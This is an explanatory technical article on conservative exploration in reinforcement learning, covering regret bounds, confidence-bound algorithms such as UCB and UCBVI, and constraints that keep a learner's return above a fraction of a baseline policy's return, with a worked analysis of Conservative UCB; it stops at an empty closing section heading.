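# Conservative exploration: reinforcement learning that keeps its returns above a fraction of a baseline policy's

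## Background: learning by trial when a working policy already exists

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. To improve, it has to explore by trying behaviour whose reward it does not yet know, and some of that behaviour turns out badly. Conservative exploration applies when a trusted way of acting, called the baseline policy, already exists. The learner may look for a better policy as long as its total reward, at every moment of learning, stays above a fixed fraction of what the baseline policy would have earned by then.

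*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small sum for each click on its landing page. Its engineers have refined the page's content over the years, but its manager suspects that other content would earn considerably more. Finding that content requires exploring, and standard learning algorithms experiment "wildly", at least at first. The resulting losses may be too large for Zonlex, which needs cash for its operations and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point in time.

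Internet companies usually run A/B tests on a small share of their traffic. This keeps losses within the limit, because if nine visitors in ten still see the old page, even very bad test pages can cost at most about a tenth of the revenue. But Wu and colleagues point out that even a good algorithm for identifying the best option may take very long when the top two are close, and that a company that stops early loses part of the possible gain.

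Similar concerns arise with dialogue systems, educational games and factory processes, where a designer may judge that the harm from a period of poor decisions would outweigh the eventual improvement. Wu and colleagues studied the simplest version of the problem, the bandit. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended it to settings where an action also changes the situation in which the next one is taken.

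### Bandits and regret

In a multi-armed bandit, the learner chooses one of A actions, or arms, in each round and receives a random reward from that arm. It does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. For Zonlex, a round is a visitor, an arm is a version of the page, and the reward is the revenue from that visitor's clicks. Each arm i has a fixed mean reward μ_i, unknown to the learner. The baseline policy is one of the arms, called the default arm.

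Regret is the standard measure of how well a learner does. If the best arm has mean reward μ*, the regret after n rounds is n·μ* minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms the learner chose. Wu and colleagues call this pseudo-regret because it leaves out the random variation in individual rewards. In their simulations the default arm has a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative has 0.6 and three others have 0.4. A learner that plays the default arm for 10,000 rounds has a regret of 1,000. One that picks among the five arms at random averages 0.46 per round and ends with a regret of 1,400. Regret grows in proportion to n whether the learner never explores or always explores. A learner succeeds only if its regret grows more slowly than that, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

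### Optimism and the square root

Learners usually rely on confidence intervals to decide how long to keep trying an arm that has done badly so far. A confidence interval is a range around an arm's observed average that contains its true mean with high probability. Its two ends are the lower and upper confidence bounds. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, the interval after s plays of an arm extends √(ψ/s) on either side of the average, where ψ grows only logarithmically with s, so a hundred times as many plays makes the interval roughly ten times narrower.

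Under the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, the learner plays the arm with the highest upper bound in each round. That arm is either good, so playing it earns a good reward, or poorly known, so playing it narrows its confidence interval. If a poorly known arm is bad, its upper bound soon falls below that of a better arm. The learner thus treats each option as if it were as good as the data still permit, a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

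To bound UCB's regret, suppose that all the intervals contain the true means and that UCB plays an arm whose mean is Δ below the best. The upper bound of the best arm is at least μ*, so the upper bound of the chosen arm must be at least μ* too. But after s plays that bound is at most the arm's mean plus 2√(L/s), where L is the value of ψ at the final round. Hence Δ ≤ 2√(L/s), and s is at most 4L/Δ². UCB therefore stops playing clearly bad arms quickly. It keeps playing nearly optimal arms for much longer, but each of those plays adds little regret. The arm contributes about 4L/Δ to the total regret.

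The worst case is an intermediate gap. If all the inferior arms have the same gap Δ, the regret is at most nΔ, the loss from playing them in every round, and also at most roughly 4AL/Δ. Both limits equal 2√(nAL) when Δ = 2√(AL/n). So the regret of UCB grows at most like the square root of the number of rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, and four times as many rounds roughly double the bound.

### Decision processes, policies and value

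Each round of a bandit problem starts afresh, but in many problems an action affects what the learner can do next. The standard model for these is the Markov decision process, which has S states, describing the situation, and A actions. Taking action a in state s yields a reward, here between 0 and 1 on average, and leads to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In a web shop, the state might be the page a visitor is on and the contents of their basket, and the action might be the offer to show next. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. Recent texts such as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) use the same definition as older ones.

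In the finite-horizon version, the process restarts after each episode of H steps. A shop visit limited to ten pages is an example. A policy's value is the average total reward it earns in one episode. If the learner follows policy π_k in episode k, its regret after K episodes is the sum over those episodes of the optimal policy's value minus the value of π_k. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, note that a bandit is the special case with one state and one-step episodes.

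The average-reward version has no restarts, as with a machine that runs day and night. Policies are judged by their gain, the long-run average reward per step. Regret after T steps is T times the best possible gain, minus the reward the learner has collected. Unlike in bandits, a policy also has a bias, the transient reward above or below its average that comes from starting in a good or bad state.

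### UCRL2 and UCBVI

Optimism also works in decision processes, but an upper bound on each action's immediate reward is no longer enough, because an action with a high immediate reward may lead to a state where later rewards are low. The UCRL2 algorithm, from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), applies optimism to the whole model. It uses its counts of rewards and transitions to build the set of statistically plausible decision processes, those whose rewards and transition probabilities lie within a confidence distance of the observed values. It searches this set for the process and policy with the highest average reward, follows that policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and then recomputes the set and the policy.

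The regret depends on how hard it is to move between states. Jaksch and colleagues define the diameter D as the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states furthest apart, using the best policy for that trip. They prove that with high probability the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most 34·DS·√(AT·log(T/δ)), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and that any algorithm has regret of at least order √(DSAT) in some process. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) lists later methods whose bounds replace D with the span of the optimal policy's bias, which is the difference between the bias's largest and smallest values. The span is never larger than D and may be much smaller.

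The reference algorithm for finite horizons is UCBVI, introduced in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017). It keeps a single estimated model and puts the optimism into the values. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step, and for every state and action it adds up the immediate reward, the estimated expected value of the next state, and a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate. A pair that the learner has never tried gets the value H, the largest possible return of an episode. The learner then takes the action with the highest total. UCBVI improves on UCRL2's dependence on S because it bounds the error in only one number for each pair, the expected value of the next state, instead of building a confidence set for all S transition probabilities.

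UCBVI has regret of order √(H²SAK) for large enough K if its bonus accounts for how much the next state's value varies. This bound assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode. If they can differ between steps, there are H times as many to learn, and the regret becomes of order √(H³SAK).

Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in general. In their hard example, the learner waits in a starting state, and its chance of entering the only state that gives reward is slightly higher if it leaves at the right moment, reaches the right state and takes the right action there. The problem then amounts to a bandit with about HSA arms, each worth up to about H. Bandit regret grows with the square root of the number of arms times the number of rounds, so over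 K episodes it is of order H·√(HSA·K) = √(H³SAK). Yang and colleagues, like others working on conservative exploration, take this as the unconstrained regret and study how much the constraint adds to it.

### Why the start is the worst part

A regret of order √K means that the average loss per episode goes to zero, but it offers no protection early on. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the best achievable worst-case regret as the smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK, ignoring constants and logarithms. HK is the maximum possible reward over K episodes, and it is the smaller term until K reaches SAH. With S = 20 states, A = 5 actions and H = 10 steps per episode, the theory therefore does not rule out losing a constant share of the maximum reward for the first 1,000 episodes. The proven bound for UCBVI has an additional term of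 order S²AH³. For the same sizes, this term exceeds HK until about 200,000 episodes, again ignoring constants, so the bound guarantees nothing before then.

These are worst cases, and real learners often do better, but the mechanism behind them is quite general. At the start every interval is wide, so the learner's choices reflect its ignorance far more than its data. In the earlier simulated bandit with four unknown arms, the best and worst arms differ by only 0.2. Yet for an error probability of one in 10,000, the simplest confidence interval in Wu and colleagues' paper still extends 0.70 to either side after 100 plays of an arm. (They also give a tighter formula, which works better in practice.) Until the intervals narrow, UCB plays the arms almost in rotation and earns about 0.46 per round, 8% less than the default arm. Zonlex could barely tolerate that loss. If the three poor arms had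 a mean reward of 0.3 instead of 0.4, the shortfall would be 20%. A page that engineers have tuned for years may well be better than most of the untested alternatives, and early exploration then loses a lot of reward.

In a decision process, a bad exploratory choice can also keep causing losses after it is made. Jaksch and colleagues observe that exploring can take the learner into a "bad part" of the process, from which it may need up to D steps to return.

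Experiments suggest that the early phase can last very long even in tiny problems. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, compared UCBVI with MVP, the algorithm for which Zhang and colleagues proved the optimal order at every K. On randomly generated processes with three states and three actions, MVP's regret began to flatten only in the runs of a million episodes. On RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer must move against a current to reach the larger reward, it did not flatten over the period they studied. UCBVI with its variance-based bonus did much better on both, and tighter constants in the bonus cut its regret on RiverSwim by a further factor of 1.87. The tests are small, with ten and four runs, but they show that the order of growth is a poor guide to early regret, where constants and lower-order terms dominate.

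Exploration therefore conflicts with the baseline requirement mainly in the early rounds. An allowance of 10% of the baseline's return grows in proportion to time, while a good learner's regret grows like the square root of time. The allowance eventually more than covers the regret, but in the first rounds it is close to zero, and that is when the learner explores most.

### Two neighbouring problems

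Offline policy improvement also starts from a baseline, but the learner cannot try actions itself. It must use logged data, such as a hospital's past treatment records, to produce a policy that with high probability is at least as good as the one that generated the data. Garcelon and colleagues note that this works only if the data are rich enough to judge alternatives, which often requires the baseline to have explored a good deal. In conservative exploration the learner collects its own data and bears any resulting loss of return as it learns.

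Constrained decision processes limit a signal separate from the reward. For example, a delivery robot might maximise parcels delivered while keeping its expected energy use below a threshold. Yang and colleagues also distinguish their problem from safe bandits, where the expected cost must stay under a threshold at each step, whatever happened before. The conservative constraint applies to the running total of the same reward that the learner maximises, so a surplus from earlier rounds can cover a loss in a later one.

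## What the constraint promises, and what it does not

In a bandit, the conservative constraint fits on one line. Write μ_0 for the mean reward of the default arm and I_s for the arm the learner plays in round s. Then in every round t,

μ_{I_1} + μ_{I_2} + … + μ_{I_t} ≥ (1−α)·μ_0·t.

The left side is the sum of the mean rewards of the arms played so far, and the right side is a fraction 1−α of what the default arm would have earned on average. The exploration budget is the left side minus the right. Playing arm i changes the budget by μ_i − (1−α)μ_0, so playing the default arm adds αμ_0. In the simulated bandit of the previous section, the default arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and the three alternatives have 0.4. With α = 0.1, each play of the default arm adds 0.05 to the budget and each play of an alternative subtracts 0.05. The learner can alternate between the two forever without breaking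 the constraint, as long as it starts with the default arm. The budget is zero before the first round, so starting with any arm whose mean is below 0.45 would break the constraint.

Wu and colleagues point out that the constraint is equivalent to a limit on regret measured against the default arm instead of the best one. It does not require the learner to improve, since a learner that always plays the default arm satisfies it. This is why papers in this field always prove a regret bound as well.

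### Which reward counts

The formula above counts mean rewards, but a company would count the money it actually received. Wu and colleagues begin with a constraint on actual rewards, requiring the learner's total to be at least a fraction 1−α of what the default arm would have given in the same rounds.

Noise can break such a constraint even when the learner makes no bad decision. Suppose that half of all visitors click on the old page, and that the number of clicks must stay above 90% of the old page's average. If the first visitor sees the old page and does not click, the total is 0, which is already below the required 0.45. After t visitors, the random variation in the total is about 0.5√t, while the constraint allows a shortfall of 0.05t. These are equal at 100 visitors, but at 10,000 the variation is about 50 and the allowed shortfall is 500, so luck matters much less than it did early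 on.

Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, still apply the constraint to received rewards. They argue that a start-up with debts to service cannot accept any probability of missing its basic earnings, and that making this probability tiny in other algorithms raises their regret. Their guarantee holds with certainty, but it needs a default arm whose reward is a known constant above zero, or at least lies within a known interval above zero. A bank deposit meets this condition, but a web page that yields a reward only when a visitor clicks does not. Wu and colleagues also apply the constraint to received rewards in adversarial bandits, where rewards follow no distribution and an arm has no mean. In that setting, they also assume that the default arm gives a fixed reward.

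For ordinary noisy rewards, the constraint applies to the total of the chosen arms' mean rewards, so a lucky or unlucky draw has no direct effect on whether the learner complies. That total is still random, because the learner's choices depend on the rewards it has seen, so the guarantee can only hold with high probability. Recent work mostly keeps this version. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, states that the constraint concerns conditional means and does not cover every path of noisy rewards. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) adapts it to a setting where the learner shows two items at a time for comparison. The constraint there counts only the better item of each pair, so showing a poor item beside a good one does not lower the learner's total.

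The constraint can also be required to hold only on average over all the runs the algorithm might have had, which is a weaker guarantee. With α = 0.1, a learner that earns nothing in one run out of ten and matches the default arm in the other nine satisfies it exactly, which is little comfort to a company that will run the algorithm once. Wu and colleagues show that a high-probability guarantee can provide the average one with only a slight change to α. For n rounds, they set the failure probability δ to 1/n and replace α with α′ = (α−δ)/(1−δ). The run then earns at least (1−α′) of the baseline's return with probability 1−δ and at least zero otherwise, so on average it earns at least (1−δ)(1−α′) = 1−α of the baseline's return. For 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, α′ is 0.09991. No similar adjustment turns an average guarantee into a high-probability one.

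### Four candidates for decision processes

In a decision process, a policy's return depends on the state in which it takes over, which earlier policies have influenced. Garcelon and colleagues therefore had to define "the learner's return so far". They considered four conditions and adopted the last.

The most direct translation replaces the mean of each arm with the gain of the policy in use. Garcelon and colleagues reject this because the gain describes only what a policy earns in the long run. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step while it stays at either of two stations, and nothing while it moves between them. One policy sends it to station A and keeps it there, another does the same for station B, and both have a gain of 1. A learner that switches between these policies at every step keeps the machine permanently in transit, so it earns nothing even though the sum of the gains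 of the policies it uses is as high as possible. If a single policy runs without interruption, its expected return differs from its gain times the number of steps by at most the span of its bias, but a learner that keeps switching may incur this difference repeatedly.

Comparing received rewards fails here, as it does in noisy bandits, because even the optimal policy, followed from the first step, can fall short through unlucky rewards and transitions. Allowing for luck would take extra slack of order √t, and Garcelon and colleagues object that this would make the condition looser and looser over time. The slack does grow in absolute terms, but it shrinks as a share of the baseline's return. It weakens the constraint most in the early steps, when it can exceed the whole requirement.

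Taking the expectation of both sides removes the effect of luck, so that the learner's average return after t steps, over all its possible runs, must reach a fraction 1−α of the baseline's average return from the same initial state. Garcelon and colleagues regard this as a reasonable requirement, and it does account for exploration leading to states the baseline would never have reached. But the learner cannot check it, because it observes only one of the runs being averaged. It could simulate its own algorithm in an estimated model of the process, but this would take too much computation, and the error in the resulting estimate would grow with t because the model does not improve fast enough to offset the growing number of simulated steps.

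Garcelon and colleagues apply their condition to the policies π_1, …, π_t that the learner actually executed, one for each step. At every t, the expected total reward from running this sequence from the initial state must be at least (1−α) times the expected total reward from running the baseline policy for t steps from the same state. They compute the first expectation with the sequence held fixed, ignoring that earlier rewards led the learner to pick these policies. They call the result a pseudo-performance, by analogy with the pseudo-regret of bandits. The sequence varies from run to run, so they require the condition to hold with high probability.

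This version can be checked, because the learner knows which policies it has run and can use its data to compute a lower confidence bound on what each one earns. But the guarantee covers the quality of the learner's policies, not the state it ends up in. Suppose a delivery robot follows a policy that has a 1% chance of sending it down a flight of stairs, and it falls. The condition still counts the policy's average return over runs with and without a fall, so the learner may comply while earning far less than the baseline.

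With a finite horizon these difficulties largely disappear, because every episode restarts. If V^π is the value of policy π, the condition becomes

V^{π_1} + V^{π_2} + … + V^{π_k} ≥ (1−α)·k·V_b for every episode k.

This is the bandit constraint with policies in place of arms and episodes in place of rounds. Yang and colleagues use it as the general definition. The constraint and the regret use the same values, so they can be compared directly. The constraint does not restrict when the reward arrives within an episode.

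### With probability 1−δ, at all times

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ, the constraint holds in every round of the run. This is stronger than guaranteeing that the constraint holds with probability at least 1−δ in each round taken separately. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the weaker guarantee would allow an average of 500 violations per run, and even at least one violation in every run.

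Wu and colleagues obtain the stronger statement from a single event F, in which every arm's confidence interval contains its true mean in every round. If F holds, a lower confidence bound on the exploration budget never exceeds the true budget, so a learner that keeps this bound at or above zero satisfies the constraint in all rounds. The intervals must be wide enough that F has probability at least 1−δ however long the run lasts. In the simplest version, the error probability allowed for an arm's interval after s plays falls as 1/s³, so its sum over all s is finite. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) uses the same argument for linear bandits, where each action has a list of numerical features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The confidence set in that paper contains the unknown weights in all rounds simultaneously with probability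 at least 1−δ.

If F fails, there is no guarantee, not even a limit on how far the return may drop below the requirement. The probability δ applies to a whole deployment, so a firm that launches 100 learners with δ = 0.05 could have up to five unprotected ones on average. The guarantee also depends on the assumptions behind the intervals. Cheng notes that the experiments in that paper do not establish robustness to drifting parameters or to a wrong assumption about the size of the noise.

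In Cheng's simulations, violations were rarer than the theory permits. With α = δ = 0.05 and 256 runs per setting, none of the algorithms with a safety check violated the constraint in any run, while the unconstrained learner violated it in 16.4% of runs in one setting. The confidence sets are evidently cautious. But Cheng calculates that 256 runs without a failure in a given setting only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate there is below 1.16%. Confirming a δ of one in 10,000 this way would take tens of thousands of runs.

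### Outages, shifted rewards and negative baselines

Because the constraint applies to a running total, it can permit very long periods of very low return. Suppose the baseline earns V_b = 1 per episode and α = 0.1. After 1,000 baseline episodes, the learner has earned 1,000 and may run at most 111 episodes with a return of zero, since the constraint requires 999.9 after 1,111 episodes. After 10,000 baseline episodes, it may run 1,111 such episodes. Better policies allow more of them, so 1,000 episodes of a new policy worth 1.2 would allow 333. If an episode is a day, Zonlex could comply with the constraint after 1,000 normal days and then have no revenue for nearly four months, which is almost certainly not what its manager meant by never losing more than 10% at any given point in time.

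A sensible learner has little reason to use its budget in this way, and an optimistic one soon drops a policy that returns nothing. But the learner's regret bound, rather than the constraint, limits such episodes, and that bound holds only while the environment behaves as the model assumes. If the process changes after 1,000 good days, the old surplus still counts, so the constraint may remain satisfied for months even if returns are poor. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that damages itself while learning to walk. Good episodes before the accident do nothing to repair the robot, so the paper imposes a limit on every episode instead.

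A different weakness appears when someone adds a constant to all rewards. This changes nothing about which policy is best or about the regret. But with V_b = 0.5 and α = 0.1 the allowed loss κ is 0.05 per episode, and after adding 1 to every return V_b is 1.5 and the allowed loss is 0.15. The same policies now have three times as much room. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does no harm, since the allowed loss and the losses themselves change by the same factor.)

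The loss that the constraint allows depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If Zonlex has revenue of 100 and fixed costs of 90, losing 10% of its revenue wipes out its profit, while losing 10% of its profit is a loss of 1. A similar issue affects an experiment in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), which used joke ratings from −10 to 10, normalised the mean rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and set α to 0.01. If the normalisation is a linear rescaling and the baseline joke has an average rating of 4, its normalised value is 0.7, and 1% of that corresponds to 0.14 points on the original scale. Applied to the original ratings, the same α would have allowed a loss of 0.04. So α means little unless a reward of zero has a natural meaning, such as no income.

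The definition fails if the baseline's value V_b is zero or negative. If V_b = 0 and rewards cannot be negative, every policy satisfies the constraint. If V_b = 0 and rewards can be negative, the allowed loss is zero whatever α is, and the ratio of the learner's return to the baseline's is undefined. With V_b = −1 and α = 0.1, the learner has to average at least −0.9, so the baseline policy violates its own constraint, and a learner that switches back to it falls further short with each episode.

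The literature avoids this problem by making assumptions about the baseline. Du and colleagues require the default arm's reward to be positive. Kazerouni and colleagues assume that the baseline's expected reward stays above some positive floor in every round, and both the bandit paper by Garcelon and colleagues and *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) make similar assumptions. Cheng needs only a baseline known not to be negative, and adds that without such a fallback the algorithm has to stop when no action passes the safety check. When rewards are costs, such as energy use or waiting times, these assumptions hold only after someone adds a constant to the rewards, and the choice of constant determines the allowed loss.

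### A fraction or a fixed amount

One remedy is to state the allowed loss in units of return, so that the learner may fall short of the baseline by at most κ per episode. Adding a constant to all rewards then has no effect, and a negative baseline causes no difficulty. Li and colleagues use this form, fixing a threshold γ for the expected return so that κ = V_b − γ. If the operator knows V_b and it never changes, the fractional and absolute forms are interchangeable, because κ = αV_b.

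The fixed and fractional forms of the constraint differ when the baseline's value is unknown or varies. An operator can set a fixed threshold γ without knowing the baseline's value V_b, and the algorithms of Li and colleagues do not require V_b either. A fractional requirement depends on V_b, so the learner needs V_b or an estimate of it. However, a fractional requirement adjusts when the baseline's value changes. In the setting of Kazerouni and colleagues, the baseline's expected reward can differ in each round, and the slack is α times the baseline's total so far. A shop that sells ten times as much in December as in June then gets ten times as much slack per day in December. A fixed slack κ that suits December may exceed the shop's entire takings on a day in June.

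Both forms allow the learner almost no loss in the first rounds. Cheng therefore adds a one-off reserve R_0 to the fractional budget, available from the first round. In that paper's experiments the baseline has a mean reward of 1 and α is 0.05, so the largest reserve tested, 2 units, equals the budget from 40 rounds of baseline play in a 200-round run. The reserve only permits more loss and, as Cheng stresses, does not make the learner's estimates any more certain.

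A constraint set as a fraction of the baseline's return can allow large total losses over long periods. An allowed loss of 0.05 per round adds up to 500 after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 after a million. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the total expected loss relative to the baseline to an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, the natural logarithm rises only from about 9 to about 14. This limit is far stricter in the long run, but it applies to the average over runs. It also relies on a randomized baseline that plays all arms, so that following the baseline teaches the learner about the alternatives.

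*SHPRR* (2026) uses additive accounting in a setting where the learner cannot fall back on the baseline. For each pull, it subtracts the reward received from the baseline's mean reward, and it limits the running total of these differences while the learner searches for the best arm. The paper also has to limit the number of pulls. The total need not rise while the learner keeps pulling a good arm, so the loss limit alone would allow it to sample indefinitely.

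### Every step or set checkpoints

Garcelon and colleagues argue in their bandit paper that a constraint on every step is often too strict, since a manager may only want to check the results every few days. They apply the constraint only at checkpoints, T rounds apart. In each round, the learner may explore if it calculates that it could still meet the constraint at the next checkpoint by playing the baseline for the remaining rounds.

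The difference is large at the start. Suppose the default arm has a mean reward of 0.5, α is 0.1 and the first checkpoint comes after 1,000 rounds, when the learner needs a total reward of 450. If it knew all the means, it could begin with 500 plays of arms with a mean of 0.4, or with 100 plays of an arm that always gives zero reward, and still reach 450 by playing the default arm for the remaining rounds. Under a constraint on every round, it would have to play the default arm first and could explore only as the budget grew. With checkpoints, however, the return may be far too low between them. After those 100 plays the learner's total reward is 0, and a constraint on every round would have required 45.

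Garcelon and colleagues prove that the extra regret due to the constraint falls as the checkpoints move apart, and that it disappears from the bound when T is large enough. But because of the theorem's constants, with five arms, a baseline of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the bound begins to improve only when T is well over 100 million rounds. Their simulations show gains much sooner. In a test with ten arms and 20,000 rounds, regret moved steadily closer to that of unconstrained UCB as T increased. In the experiment with jokes, checkpoints at intervals of 5 to 12% of the run also brought regret closer to the unconstrained learner's.

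Wu and colleagues consider a constraint that is checked only once, in the last round. Their lower bound on regret holds even then, so worst-case regret is still of the same order under this much weaker requirement. In their simulations, however, an algorithm with only a final check had much lower regret than their own algorithm, because it could explore early.

All of this helps only if the learner knows the timetable of checks in advance. If the operator guarantees only a minimum interval between checks, the learner can plan with that minimum. If the intervals are random with a known distribution, it can plan with an interval short enough to be safe with high probability. If a check may come at any moment, the learner has to satisfy the constraint at every step.

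## The exploration budget, worked out for bandits

In the simulated bandit with μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each play of the default arm adds the allowed loss κ = αμ_0 = 0.05 to the exploration budget, and each play of a poor arm uses up 0.05. Each play of the best arm, which has a mean of 0.6, adds 0.15.

The learner may know the default arm's mean reward, μ_0, from its long record, but it does not know how much reward it will lose by trying the other arms. Conservative UCB, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2016, therefore estimates the budget pessimistically. It explores only if the constraint would hold even if every arm were as bad as it plausibly could be given the data.

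### Conservative UCB step by step

In each round t, the algorithm first computes confidence bounds for every arm. For an alternative arm i played N_i times, the upper bound is the average observed reward plus √(ψ/N_i). The lower bound λ_i is the average minus the same amount, or zero if that is negative, because mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. An untried arm has a lower bound of zero and an infinite upper bound. For the default arm, both bounds equal μ_0.

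The algorithm then picks the arm J with the highest upper bound, which is the arm that ordinary UCB would play. Before playing it, the algorithm estimates what the budget would be afterwards:

ξ = N_0·μ_0 + (sum over the alternatives of N_i·λ_i) + λ_J − (1−α)·μ_0·t.

The algorithm plays J if ξ is at least zero and the default arm otherwise. As explained earlier, this rule satisfies the constraint in every round as long as all the confidence intervals hold.

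The estimate uses an arm's current lower bound as the value of every past play of that arm. If the learner played an arm 50 times while knowing almost nothing about it, and later finds out that it is good, the estimated value of all 50 plays rises at once.

Wu and colleagues also consider a fallback that plays the arm with the highest lower confidence bound instead of always returning to the default. When the confidence intervals hold, this adds at least as much to the budget and incurs no more regret, so they prefer it in practice. They argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor, and they analyse the simpler rule of always returning to the default.

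### The first rounds

In round 1, UCB would play an untried arm. Conservative UCB counts the reward from that play as zero, while the constraint requires 0.45, so ξ is −0.45 and the algorithm plays the default arm. Each default play raises ξ by 0.05. By round 10, nine default plays have earned 4.5, which equals the required 10 × 0.45, so ξ is zero and the algorithm makes its first exploratory play.

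One noisy reward is too little evidence to raise the arm's lower bound above zero, so the next exploratory play has to wait until round 20. As long as every alternative has a lower bound of zero, a share α of the rounds goes to exploration, whatever the value of μ_0, so Conservative UCB starts out like an A/B test on a tenth of the traffic.

This phase can last a long time. With Wu and colleagues' tighter interval formula and an error probability of one in 10,000, the interval extends 0.42 on either side of the average after 100 plays. If each observed average equals the arm's true mean, the lower bound of the 0.6 arm first rises above zero after 48 plays. By then UCB has played each poor arm about 27 times, for a total of roughly 130 exploratory plays, which take about 1,300 rounds. The true budget is then about 60, enough for more than 1,000 further plays of poor arms, but the algorithm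 still estimates it at close to zero.

Exploration then speeds up. After 100 plays of the 0.6 arm, its lower bound is 0.18, so those plays count for 18 units of reward instead of none, which allows another 40 plays valued at zero. After about 790 plays the lower bound passes 0.45, and from then on playing the best arm adds to the budget even by the pessimistic estimate.

### The regret theorem and the last conservative round

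Write Δ_i for the difference between the best arm's mean and arm i's, A for the number of arms including the default, and L for the value of ψ in the final round n. Wu and colleagues assume that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. They prove that with probability at least 1−δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and its regret after n rounds is at most

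Σ (4L/Δ_i + Δ_i) + 2AΔ_b/κ + (6L/κ) · Σ Δ_b / max{Δ_i, Δ_b − Δ_i}.

Both sums run over the alternative arms, and the first leaves out optimal arms. The first sum is the usual regret of UCB. The other two terms are the regret from playing the default arm, and the main step of the proof is to show that the algorithm cannot play that arm too often.

Suppose that all the intervals hold and that the default arm is not optimal. The best arm's upper bound is at least μ*, which is larger than μ_0, so the default arm never has the highest upper bound. The algorithm plays it only when the budget test fails. Let τ be the last round in which this happens, and let N_0 and N_i count the plays before τ. Because the test failed in round τ,

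N_0·μ_0 + Σ N_i·λ_i + λ_J < (1−α)·μ_0·τ.

The term λ_J is at least zero, so the inequality still holds without it. The round number τ equals N_0 + Σ N_i + 1. Substituting this and collecting the terms with N_0 on the left gives

κ·N_0 < (1−α)μ_0 + Σ N_i·((1−α)μ_0 − λ_i).

The left side is the total reward that the default plays have earned above the requirement. The right side is how far the alternatives have fallen short of the requirement by the pessimistic estimate, plus the requirement for one more round. There can be many default plays only if the alternatives' estimated shortfall is very large.

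An arm's true mean exceeds its lower bound by at most two half-widths of the interval, or 2√(L/N_i). The estimated cost of arm i is therefore at most

N_i·((1−α)μ_0 − μ_i) + 2√(L·N_i).

If arm i is worse than the constraint requires, both terms grow with N_i. But UCB plays an arm with gap Δ_i at most 4L/Δ_i² + 1 times, which limits the cost to 8L/Δ_i + 2. If arm i is better than the constraint requires, the first term is negative and eventually outweighs the square root. For the best arm, the cost peaks at L/(Δ_b + κ) and then falls, however often the learner plays it. A short calculation covers the arms in between, and the cost of any alternative is at most 8L/max{Δ_i, Δ_b − Δ_i} + 2. (The published proof allows for only one half-width where two are needed, which is why the theorem has a 6 instead of an 8. The order of the bound does not change.)

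Dividing the total by κ gives an upper bound on the number of default plays, and multiplying that by Δ_b bounds their regret. Since max{Δ_i, Δ_b − Δ_i} is at least Δ_b/2, the baseline gap cancels, and each alternative adds at most about 16L/κ. The total regret is then of order √(nAL) + AL/κ. The first term is the regret of unconstrained UCB. The second comes from the constraint and grows with n only through L. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an added term of order A/κ in the worst case.

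Because of this cancellation, a bad baseline does not ruin the bound. Each default play adds more regret when Δ_b is large, but the algorithm can confirm sooner that the best arm beats the baseline. If the baseline is nearly optimal and the other arms are clearly worse, the added regret is much smaller than AL/κ, even for a very small α.

The theorem is of little use for short runs. With the means of the simulated bandit, α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, L is about 18. By the pessimistic estimate, each poor arm can then use up to about 450 of the budget, and the best arm up to 120. Dividing the total by κ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 29,500 default plays, almost three times the length of the run.

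### BudgetFirst

A simpler approach, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst and use for comparison, is to save first and explore later. Suppose a version of UCB has regret of at most R over n rounds, with high probability. The learner plays the default arm for R/κ rounds, which saves R, so later exploration can't exhaust the budget. It then runs UCB without any checks.

Each of those rounds adds Δ_b to the regret. Since Δ_b may be a sizeable constant, the regret can be of order R/κ. R is of order √(nA), up to logarithmic factors, so the constraint multiplies the regret by 1/κ, which is a factor of 20 when κ = 0.05. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the amount that BudgetFirst has to save but barely changes the added regret of Conservative UCB.

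In the simulated bandit, with four unknown arms and the bound 2√(nAL) from the background section, R is about 1,700 for 10,000 rounds. BudgetFirst would have to save for 34,000 rounds, so it would never explore. It would finish saving before the end only in runs longer than about 117,000 rounds. This is partly because R covers the worst regret UCB could have, without accounting for UCB soon earning more than the baseline. Yang and colleagues later calculated the necessary savings more tightly and got a much better result for this kind of algorithm.

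### What the simulation found

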